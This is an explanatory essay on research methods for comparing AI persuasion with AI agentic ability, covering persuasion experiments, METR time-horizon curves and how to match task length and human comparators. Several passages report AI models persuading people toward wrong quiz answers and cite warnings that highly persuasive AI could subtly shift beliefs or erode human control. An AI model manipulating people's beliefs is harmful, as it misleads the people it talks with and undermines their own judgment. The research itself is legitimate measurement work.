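# Designing matched comparisons of AI persuasion and AI agency

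## How AI persuasion and AI agency are usually tested

Researchers measure AI persuasion and AI agency separately. Persuasion means changing what a person believes or does through conversation or messages. Agency means completing a multi-step task with tools and without human help, such as using a command line to fix a broken program. A common view, that AI systems persuade well but act unreliably, has rested on very different tests. Persuasion tests are mostly chats of a few minutes and often compare AI with online survey workers, while agency tests include tasks that can take a skilled professional a full day.

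### A persuasion experiment, step by step

In a persuasion experiment, a persuader, who may be a human or an AI, argues for a position and tries to change the mind of a person called the persuadee. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the standard design. Each persuadee first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text chat with a human or an AI that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadee rated the same proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic between the two ratings.

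The control conversation is needed because people's ratings drift a little when they answer the same question twice in fifteen minutes, even if nobody tries to persuade them. A persuader's effect is the average second rating among the persuadees who met that persuader, minus the control group's average second rating, in percentage points (pp). If the control group ends at 50, the people who talked to a human at 55, and the people who talked to an AI at 63, the human effect is 5 pp and the AI effect is 13 pp. The AI advantage, meaning the AI's result minus the human comparators' result on the same task, is 8 pp. These round figures are close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured with ordinary online workers as the human persuaders. The control average cancels out when calculating the AI advantage, but the control group is still needed to show whether the AI beat a competent persuader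 or a useless one.

An older experiment, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), used a quiz instead of an attitude scale. People often cite it under Philipp Schoenegger, who was lead author when it first appeared in May 2025. The study recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 served as persuaders. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, as the control group. The others chatted in real time with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should push the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they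 had pushed.

Quiz takers went along with Claude on 67.5% of the questions and with the human persuaders on 59.9%. Each question had two answers, and either was equally likely to be the target, so a quiz taker who ignored the chat would still comply half the time. Compared with that 50% baseline, Claude raised compliance by about 17.5 points and the humans by about 10, which makes the 7.6-point difference between them larger than it looks. Claude's lead was widest on questions where it argued for the wrong answer (45.7% compliance against 35.4%). There was less room to differ when the persuader argued for the right answer, since people working alone already got 70% of the questions right.

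This early result comes from a model that is now several generations old, and the human persuaders were a weak comparison group. They were ordinary Prolific participants who typed about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Claude's lead also shrank by roughly one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to a fitted lead of about 4 points by the tenth question, while the human persuaders held steady. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for a wrong answer, so quiz takers may have learned to discount its advice. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found no significant overall lead over humans, but they had to reuse the human results from the first experiment, so this comparison was not randomized.

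Other studies in this tradition use a similar design. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants held short debates against a human or GPT-4, and some opponents had basic personal data about the participants. GPT-4 with that data was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the pairs where the two differed. However, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and humans. Results varied greatly between studies, and interactive chats, for instance, persuaded more than single messages. The pool of studies was small and included models such as GPT-4 and the Claude 3 family, which newer models have long since surpassed. Hackenburg and colleagues tested mostly newer models and found that AI was more persuasive than even professional canvassers.

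### Timing people, then running the AI

Agent tests measure how long a task an AI can finish by itself. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research nonprofit, set out the best-known method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

The method starts with a set of agent tasks, which are self-contained pieces of work with a defined test of success. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in a molecular simulation's input files. An eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

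METR then pays professionals in the relevant field, called baseliners, to do the same tasks as the AI, and times them. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimate the human time. Each AI attempts each task about eight times, and automatic scoring marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

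Success rates fall as human time rises, and a logistic curve describes the fall:

logit p(t) = b (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p(t) is the AI's probability of success on tasks of that length. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). The slope b sets how steeply success drops, with each doubling of t lowering the log-odds by b. The time horizon h is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even.

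An AI with a time horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7 has a predicted success rate of 80% on a 15-minute task, which is two doublings below the horizon and so has a logit of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the logit is −1.4 and the predicted rate is 20%. This slope is fairly realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time, which implies slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. Much of AI agents' reputation for unreliability comes from this pattern, in which an AI that sometimes finishes a four-hour task still fails some half-hour tasks.

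The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can manage, based on how long the task takes a person rather than how long it takes the AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running page of measurements, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

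The same proportional increase in human time also adds more difficulty for an AI in some parts of the scale than in others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The typical persuasion chat lasts 14 minutes, which is within the range where difficulty barely rises.

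A more serious problem for a comparison with persuasion is that the curve contains no human success rate. Human times come only from people who succeeded, and many failed on the longer tasks. In the two suites that contain those tasks, professionals met the target in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%). That is close to an AI's 50% success rate at its time horizon, but the two figures cover different mixtures of tasks, so they do not show that AI and professionals are level. A time horizon therefore cannot be used as a measure of AI's advantage over people. To measure that advantage, a researcher needs the human pass rate on the same tasks, under the same time limit.

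METR has changed its tests since 2025 as AI systems have improved. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

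### The claim that persuasion comes first

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this could have very strange results. University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman predicted which ability would come first but gave no test for either threshold.

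Not all earlier warnings about persuasive AI included that ordering. Some months before the post, Burtell and Woodside (2023) argued in *Artificial Influence* that widespread, highly persuasive systems could contribute to a loss of human control over the future. Their examples included companion chatbots such as Xiaoice and Replika. Users form relationships with these chatbots over months, which is very different from a 14-minute chat with a stranger about housing policy.

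Altman later moved to a different worry. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, he described a model that talks to the whole world and "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. This later worry is about reach, so a modest effect on each person would be enough. A head-to-head experiment bears much more directly on the 2023 worry, provided agent tasks can roughly stand in for general intelligence. Such tasks cover only part of general intelligence, and METR's cover mostly software.

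### Two traditions, two sets of conditions

Even allowing for that, comparing published persuasion and agent results does not test the claim, because the test conditions differ in nearly every way that could affect the results.

| | Persuasion tests | Agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | One sitting; a median of 14 minutes per chat in Hackenburg and colleagues | From 1 second to 30 hours of human time in Kwa and colleagues |
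| Human comparators | Mostly online crowd workers; recently also elite debaters and canvassers | Skilled professionals in the task's field |
| Stakes | Small bonuses in most studies, prizes of up to £1,000 in Hackenburg and colleagues; persuadees have little or nothing to lose | Contract pay for baseliners; automatic scoring, with no client who depends on the work |

Persuasion tests usually involve short tasks and mostly untrained competitors, both of which should help the AI. Agent tests usually involve long tasks and trained competitors. An AI that is equally strong in both domains could therefore appear good at persuasion and poor at agent tasks.

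### The gap between the domains

The quantity that would test the claim is a difference of two differences:

gap between the domains = (AI − humans, in persuasion) − (AI − humans, in agent tasks)

Each bracketed term measures AI's advantage over people, and both terms have to be on the same scale. A positive gap means that AI performs better relative to people in persuasion than in agent tasks, even if it doesn't beat people at either.

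The gap between an AI's advantage over humans in persuasion and its advantage in agency can change with the tasks and the humans chosen for comparison. In a hypothetical example, an AI wins over 68% of the people it tries to persuade and crowd workers win over 60%, an advantage of 8 points. On eight-hour agent tasks, the same AI passes 40% and professionals pass 75%, an advantage of −35 points, so the gap is 43 points. If the agent tasks took only 15 minutes, the AI might pass 90% and the professionals 95%. If the AI were also compared with professional persuaders who win over 65%, its advantages would be 3 points in persuasion and −5 in agency, and the gap would fall to 8 points even though the AI still wins over 68%. If the AI passed 98% of the short tasks, the gap would be zero, and if the professionals also passed only 90%, it would be −5 points, with the larger advantage in agency.

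In general terms, P(c) is the AI advantage in persuasion and A(c) is the AI advantage in agent tasks under conditions c, meaning a given task length, kind of comparator and level of stakes. The usual persuasion conditions are c₁ and the usual agent conditions are c₂. Comparing published results gives P(c₁) − A(c₂). Under agent conditions, a fair comparison is P(c₂) − A(c₂), so the error in the published comparison is P(c₁) − P(c₂), the amount by which AI's persuasive advantage changes when the work gets longer and the rivals better. Under persuasion conditions, the fair comparison is P(c₁) − A(c₁), and the error is A(c₁) − A(c₂). The two fair comparisons need not agree. AI's advantage could be larger in persuasion than in agent tasks in hour-long contests against professionals, but smaller in ten-minute contests against novices, people with no training or work experience in the task's field.

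Testing agency under persuasion conditions would probably make AI look stronger. For an AI with a time horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts success on about 97% of 14-minute tasks. The curve is only a rough guide this far from the horizon, but if the figure is about right, professionals could lead by at most about 3 points. Crowd workers with no programming experience would probably do much worse than AI on a 14-minute software repair, and the AI advantage could easily exceed the roughly 8 points that AI gains over similar people in persuasion. Very easy tasks are a poor measure of differences in ability, though, because any gap disappears when everyone passes.

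The choice of people to compare an AI with matters even within one profession. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The same AI may therefore look more capable when compared with contractors than with maintainers.

The effects of stakes are harder to predict. Stakes include the performer's pay, what the persuadee or client could lose, and the harm an error does. Liu and colleagues point out that changing one's mind about a quiz question has few social consequences, which may make people easier to persuade than they would be about a view they have defended in front of friends. If higher stakes reduced human and AI persuasion by the same proportion, the AI's advantage in points would shrink too. In agency tests, better pay might make the human baseliners work faster, which would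 lower the human time for every task and shorten the AI's time horizon, even though the AI had not changed.

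## Making task length mean the same thing in both domains

A task can be long in active time, calendar time, number of sessions, or number of steps that depend on one another. Active time is the time a person spends working on the task, while calendar time also includes the waits between sessions. A fundraiser who phones the same donor for ten minutes every month for a year puts in two hours of active time over twelve sessions, the same active time as a programmer who repairs a database in one two-hour sitting.

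These measures can give different results even for similar work. Milner, Sarfan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient outcomes and session dose in a randomized controlled trial*, analyzed two versions of a sleep treatment for people with serious mental illness. They estimated that the best dose was six sessions for the shortened version and eight for the standard one, a third more. But the standard sessions were meant to last 50 minutes and the shortened ones 20, so the standard version's total active time would be more than three times as long (400 minutes compared with 120).

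Studies of AI agents time people while they work, so both domains can use active time. Calendar time would make persuasion look longer because people take days to reply. But you can't tell from active time alone whether a task is one long task or several short ones.

### Long tasks and repeated short ones

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Its contrasting example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

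The same rule applies to persuasion. A canvasser who talks to a thousand voters for 14 minutes each spends 233 hours talking, but a thousand canvassers could finish the job in 14 minutes, so the task is 14 minutes long. An AI that holds a million such chats at once has wide reach, but its success in them is not evidence that it can do a long persuasion task.

Winning over one person can be a long task if the later conversations depend on the earlier ones. Suppose a charity worker wants a landowner to sell a field for a nature reserve. At the first meeting, the landowner talks only about the price. At the second, the charity worker learns that the landowner is really worried about a tenant farmer, and the third meeting will fail unless the charity worker has talked to the tenant first. Three persuaders could not divide this job between them without sharing what they learned. But if the charity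 worker just repeats the same pitch to the same landowner on three visits, that is a short task done three times.

There is some evidence that continuity matters in human persuasion. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Among threads with the same number of replies, posters changed their minds more often when a single challenger did the arguing than when several did. Dependence between replies would produce this pattern, although Tan and colleagues point out that opening arguments that attract several challengers may already have been weaker.

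An experiment could test for dependence directly. In a random half of the campaigns, the researchers would replace the persuader midway with an equally skilled one who has not seen the earlier conversations. If the replacements do as well as the persuaders who stayed, the campaign is a series of short tasks. The same test works for agent tasks, with a new baseliner taking over half-finished work without notes.

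### How to time a persuasion task

Chat length in published experiments is a poor measure of task length because it depends on the platform's rules and the persuadee's patience. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed two to ten turns, each consisting of a message from the persuadee and a reply, and the persuadee could leave after the second turn. Conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had the same limits and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, although participants could have left after two turns and still been paid. Unlike a programmer, who can stop when the program works, the persuader in these studies stopped when the persuadee left or the turns ran out, whether or not the persuadee had changed their mind.

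To match the definition for agent tasks more closely, researchers can define the length of a persuasion task as the active time a professional persuader needs to reach a set outcome with a given persuadee. They have to choose a pass-or-fail outcome in advance, such as moving the persuadee from below 50 to above 50 on a 0 to 100 agreement scale.

The description of the persuadee has to include their starting view. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 percentage points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among people at the 75th. Part of that difference may be because people who already agreed had less room to change.

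METR can give the same broken program to four engineers, but four persuaders can't each start from scratch with the same person. The "given persuadee" therefore has to be a class of similar people, matched on the issue, their starting rating and their knowledge of the issue.

Researchers also need to know when the persuadee changed their mind. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement after every message from GPT-5. About half of them barely moved. The others moved a lot early and then drifted partly back, but their average final shift was still about eleven times as large as the first group's. Measuring the time until someone first crosses 50 would therefore count some people who later cross back. It is safer to count only crossings that last until the end of the conversation and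 still hold at a later check. Repeated ratings might also influence people, so a random subset should give ratings only before and after the conversation.

### A worked example

In this invented example, professional canvassers talk to 100 mild opponents of a policy and 100 firm opponents. The canvassers have up to 90 minutes of active time with each person, and nobody leaves early.

| Active time | Mild opponents won over | Firm opponents won over |
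|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 38 | 16 |
| 45 minutes | 50 | 21 |
| 60 minutes | 57 | 24 |
| 90 minutes | 62 | 26 |

Half of the mild opponents are persuaded within 45 minutes, so persuading a mild opponent is a 45-minute task. METR's usual method is to take the geometric mean of the successful times. If each success falls in the middle of its time interval, that method gives roughly 21 minutes for both mild and firm opponents, even though firm opponents are far harder to persuade. This is because the method ignores failures, and the two classes differ mainly in how often persuasion fails.

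The 45-minute figure has no equivalent for firm opponents, because the canvassers never persuade half of them. Real studies could have this problem. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only 24% to 34% of initial opponents supported the policy after talking to a human persuader, depending on the type of persuader, compared with 48% after talking to an AI.

Giving the persuader more time may not raise the success rate to half. AHRQ's *Treating Tobacco Use and Dependence* (2008), a US government guideline, pools 35 studies of counseling for smokers. About 11% of smokers quit with no counseling, 19% with 4 to 30 minutes in total, 27% with 31 to 90 minutes, 28% with 91 to 300 minutes, and 26% with more than 300 minutes. The figures come from different studies, and those with the most counseling may have had the most dependent smokers, but they give no evidence that a few more hours would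 bring the quit rate to half.

Tan and colleagues found a sharper drop on ChangeMyView, where challengers had almost no chance of success after five rounds of back-and-forth with the original poster. This is probably because easily persuaded posters concede early, leaving the stubborn ones in the long exchanges, and not because the length itself causes failure. To measure the effect of extra time, researchers have to assign the time limit at random.

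When most professional attempts fail, researchers can accurately report the task length only as "more than 90 minutes", or whatever the limit was. They can add the success rate at that limit, here 26%, and the time needed to reach a lower rate that both classes attain. The canvassers win over 20% of the mild opponents in 15 minutes and 20% of the firm opponents in about 42. Researchers could also choose an easier outcome, such as a ten-point shift, but that is a different task and needs its own timing. Dropping the firm opponents would be a mistake, because it would leave only people who are easy to persuade.

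Dividing the length of a persuasive chat by its success rate gives the average time per conversion, not the length of a task. METR made this adjustment for a computer-use benchmark in 2025, dividing human times by the 72% success rate to allow for failures. The same calculation for Hackenburg and colleagues' 14-minute chats gives 41 to 58 minutes for each opponent won over by a human. But a canvasser would spend those minutes on three or four different people, which is a short task repeated under METR's own rule.

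Real persuadees also leave early. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Milner and colleagues used for their sleep treatment, is designed for this. It estimates the share of people still unpersuaded at time t as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of people still talking and unpersuaded just before time tᵢ, dᵢ is the number who come round at that time, and the product covers all such times up to t. The length of the task is the time at which S(t) first falls to one half. If 20 of 100 people come round in the first 15 minutes, S is 0.8. If another 20 then leave, and 15 of the remaining 60 come round in the next 15 minutes, S falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The estimated success rate is 40%, although the canvassers actually won over only 35 people.

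That estimate assumes that the people who left would have been persuaded at the same rate as those who stayed, which is doubtful if they left because the canvasser annoyed them. People can also leave because they have already benefited. In the sleep trial, 20% of the patients who dropped out had improved meaningfully by the middle of treatment. Researchers should therefore also report the plain count, counting everyone who left unpersuaded as a failure.

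A length measured in a well-run trial may not hold elsewhere either. *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* describes an influential estimate that half of therapy patients had measurably improved by their eighth session. Later research in ordinary clinics found that only 20% improved, after an average of five sessions.

### Does length predict difficulty?

Matching tasks on length makes them equally hard only if length predicts difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicted difficulty well overall on METR's software tasks, but difficulty barely changed with length between 2 and 30 minutes.

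They also give a checklist for any scale that expresses AI ability in outside units such as human minutes. In plain terms, it asks:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that the scale is meant to cover?
2. Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability enough to predict the results?
3. Do the units have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks, and has someone measured them well?
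4. Do the units predict which tasks the AI will fail?
5. Does the same step along the scale always mean the same change in difficulty?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes and test the other two. That assumption is harder to make for persuasion, because text chats between paid strangers represent only part of real persuasion, and minutes have no constant meaning when persuadees can end a chat whenever they like. Defining task length in terms of professional time should fix the second problem. Answering the fourth question then requires many classes of persuadee, each with a professional time, and several AI systems of different strength to try to persuade them.

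Nobody appears to have run that test, but Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) come close for written work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of what workers do, turned them into short written scenarios, and collected responses from 41 language models released between 2023 and 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether a manager would accept the response without edits. The study contains more than 60,000 of these ratings.

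The models' responses passed 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. A task ten times as long had log-odds of success only 0.27 lower, which takes a 60% success rate down to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −1.08 in METR's software data, four times as steep. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the slope, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

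The slope also varied by type of job. It was −0.29 in computer and mathematical work, −0.24 in community and social service, and −0.18 in sales. In about half of the job families, including legal work, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sales and social service are the closest to persuasion. But the models wrote only a single response of up to 700 words, and the study leaves out work that needs repeated exchanges with other people, which is most of what a persuader does.

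These slopes are weak by a standard METR has used. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the success curve to nine existing benchmarks and treated a time horizon as not meaningful if most models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length. Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is about 0.08 per doubling. Even in their steepest job family, personal care and service, the slope is only 0.12.

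METR found that length predicted difficulty strongly in competitive programming and weakly in questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model from Google, answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspected that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as one about a short video. The price of freelance programming jobs also predicted difficulty poorly. Where length predicts difficulty weakly, METR suggested that a plain percentage score may be more informative than a time horizon.

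More recent studies of computer use fall in between. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that 44% of tasks that take a skilled person under 30 minutes were hard for AI agents, compared with 76% of those taking over two hours. Some short tasks were hard because of what the agent had to see or click. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) measures task length by the number of actions in the best known solution, rather than in minutes. Across 120 tasks and eight models, success was 43 points lower on the longest tasks in a family than on the shortest, although this does not prove that the extra length caused the failures.

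The number of dependent steps may explain much of this variation. Mertens and colleagues propose a model in which the number of dependent steps, which must all go right, grows with task time T as T^γ, and an AI fails once it makes a fatal mistake. The slope of the success curve is then −γ/σ, where σ is the spread in how many steps the AI can get through. If longer tasks add few dependent steps, γ is small and the curve is nearly flat.

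Adding steps makes an agent task harder to complete, but adding messages may often make persuasion more likely to succeed. If an agent task has ten steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the task about 60% of the time. A persuader who sends ten messages, each with an independent 5% chance of winning the person over, succeeds about 40% of the time. Real messages are not independent, and a single insult can end a conversation. Still, a persuader can usually recover from a weak argument, while a program with one wrong line may not run at all.

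### Matching on success rates as well as minutes

If length predicts persuasion success only weakly, matching tasks by length will not match them by difficulty. Suppose an AI succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks in both domains. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is typical of METR's software tasks, its success rate on one-hour tasks would be 55%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for sales, it would be 78%. Lengthening the tasks would therefore create a 23-point gap between the domains.

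Researchers therefore need to pretest the tasks on professionals and match them on success rate at a common time limit. In the worked example, half of the mild opponents change their minds within 45 minutes, so a suitable match would be a software repair that half of professional programmers finish within 45 minutes. The programmers' success rate has to include everyone who attempts the repair, including those who fail.

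The match holds only at that time limit. Given 90 minutes, 90% of the programmers might finish the repair, while the canvassers would still have won over only 62% of the mild opponents. A study of several task lengths needs a separate match at each one, and should report the AI advantage at each length instead of fitting a single time horizon for persuasion.

Measuring these success rates takes many more attempts than timing a task does. METR typically has about four people try each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 25 points with four attempts and 5 points with 100. The main experiment should also use new professionals who weren't in the pretest, and only the new professionals' results should count toward the AI advantage. Some tasks will have met the 50% target in the pretest by luck, and fresh attempts will show how hard they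 really are.

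## AI against expert persuaders in a single conversation

Few persuasion experiments have set AI against professional persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four that did between October 2025 and May 2026, and a follow-up survey in September 2026. Their 6,923 persuadees held 18,978 text conversations. Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals, and the fourth measured donations to a charity. The researchers preregistered all four, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

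### Who the AI competed against

The weakest opponents were 132 Prolific workers who roughly mirrored the UK population. Claude beat similar people in the quiz experiment often cited as Schoenegger et al. To find better amateurs, Hackenburg and colleagues first ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations. Only the most persuasive advanced after each of the four rounds. Roughly the top tenth were invited to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

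The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and eleven continental champions. They had competed for nearly nine years on average. They voted on which policy proposals to argue for, and every other group had to use the proposals they chose.

Only the canvassers were paid to persuade people as a regular job. All 19 worked for AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career.

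| Group | Persuaders | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of tournament chats |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice chats |
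| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Same prizes | 7 days' notice |

For each conversation, persuaders earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effect as a fraction of the AI's. Someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50, so even a debater with no chance of winning a prize had a reason to try hard in every chat.

The AI also had some preparation. The researchers used six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the attitude experiments they told each model to concentrate on facts and evidence. That instruction came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which compared eight strategies in the same chat format. The factual strategy beat a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.3 points, and the second-best strategy beat the plain instruction by 1.4. The AI therefore started with a strategy that earlier research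 had found most persuasive in this format, while the debaters had about five practice chats and no feedback on how persuasive they had been.

Persuadees did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers never asked them to guess, because most would return for more conversations and the question might have made them wary.

### The AI's lead over each group

The AI beat all four groups. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show how far sampling error could plausibly have moved each estimate.

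| Group | Human effect (pp) | AI advantage (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI's effect was about 13 points in every row, so nearly all the variation in its advantage comes from differences between the groups of human persuaders. Replacing crowd workers with elite debaters cuts the advantage by 3.6 points, or 44%, and replacing them with canvassers cuts it by 2.3 points, or 28%. A study that compared AI with crowd workers in persuasion but with professionals in agent tasks would overstate the AI's advantage in persuasion by about that much, even before any change in length or stakes.

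It is less clear why the better groups did better. The selected laypeople had been selected through a tournament, but they also earned twice as much per hour as the random ones, had three hours of practice and knew the task four days ahead, and any of these could have helped. It is also unclear why the canvassers, despite their long careers, seem to have done no better than the selected laypeople. The difference between those two groups is well within the margin of error, but a large benefit from professional experience should have been visible.

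Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, as 43 debaters took part twice. The highest was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

This result is less decisive than it sounds. A random layperson held only about eight conversations, far too few to measure one person's skill, so the statistical model pulls each person's estimate toward their group's average, which makes extreme scores rare. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but about 16 would have been significantly higher by luck if all the humans had been as good as the AI. The model also estimates how much true skill varies within each group. From this, the researchers calculated that a new persuader from any of the groups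 would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. That figure assumes that skill follows a bell curve, which is hard to check at the far end, where an extremely rare talent would be.

The AI led on all ten policy proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups of the people being persuaded. The lead was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among people who knew a lot (5.4 points).

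### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment gave the humans a better chance by bringing 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each had moved the persuadee, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Then they argued the same issues again for the same prizes.

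After coaching, the debaters' messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more claims that a fact-checker could verify. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI still led them by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7). The right comparison is with the 6.0-point lead over uncoached debaters that the researchers found when they reanalyzed the first two experiments together, not the 4.6 points in the table.

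The same experiment included a handicapped AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as a debater. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second.

The waiting was easy to arrange, but the models followed word limits only loosely, and some kept overshooting. The researchers dealt with this by resetting the requested length every day:

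ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of the planned conversations already finished, and ℓ is the length to ask for next. Suppose the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 over the first half of its conversations. The formula gives (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45, so the model should be asked for 45 words in the second half. The final average was 55 words, slightly above the goal but close to what the debaters wrote.

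The AI tied with the coached debaters when its message length and reply speed were limited. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI beat the limited one by 4.2 points. It took both coaching the debaters and limiting the AI to produce the tie. Because the experiment limited length and speed together, it doesn't show whether people respond to the long messages, the instant replies or the combination. It also doesn't settle whether a fair test should slow the AI down at all.

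### Why the AI was more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. An automated fact-checker counted about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation with the unrestricted AI and about 12 with the handicapped one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

Persuadees' ratings of their partners fit this account. When the AI was slower and briefer, they rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, while their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only six or seven points. An explanation based purely on the AI's warmth and patience would predict a different pattern. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening also did no better than those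 who had relied on facts.

The 89% is a correlation between group averages, though, and only four of the 13 groups were human. Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a randomly assigned instruction to use facts raised persuasion. This supports the same explanation but doesn't show that claims account for all of the AI's lead.

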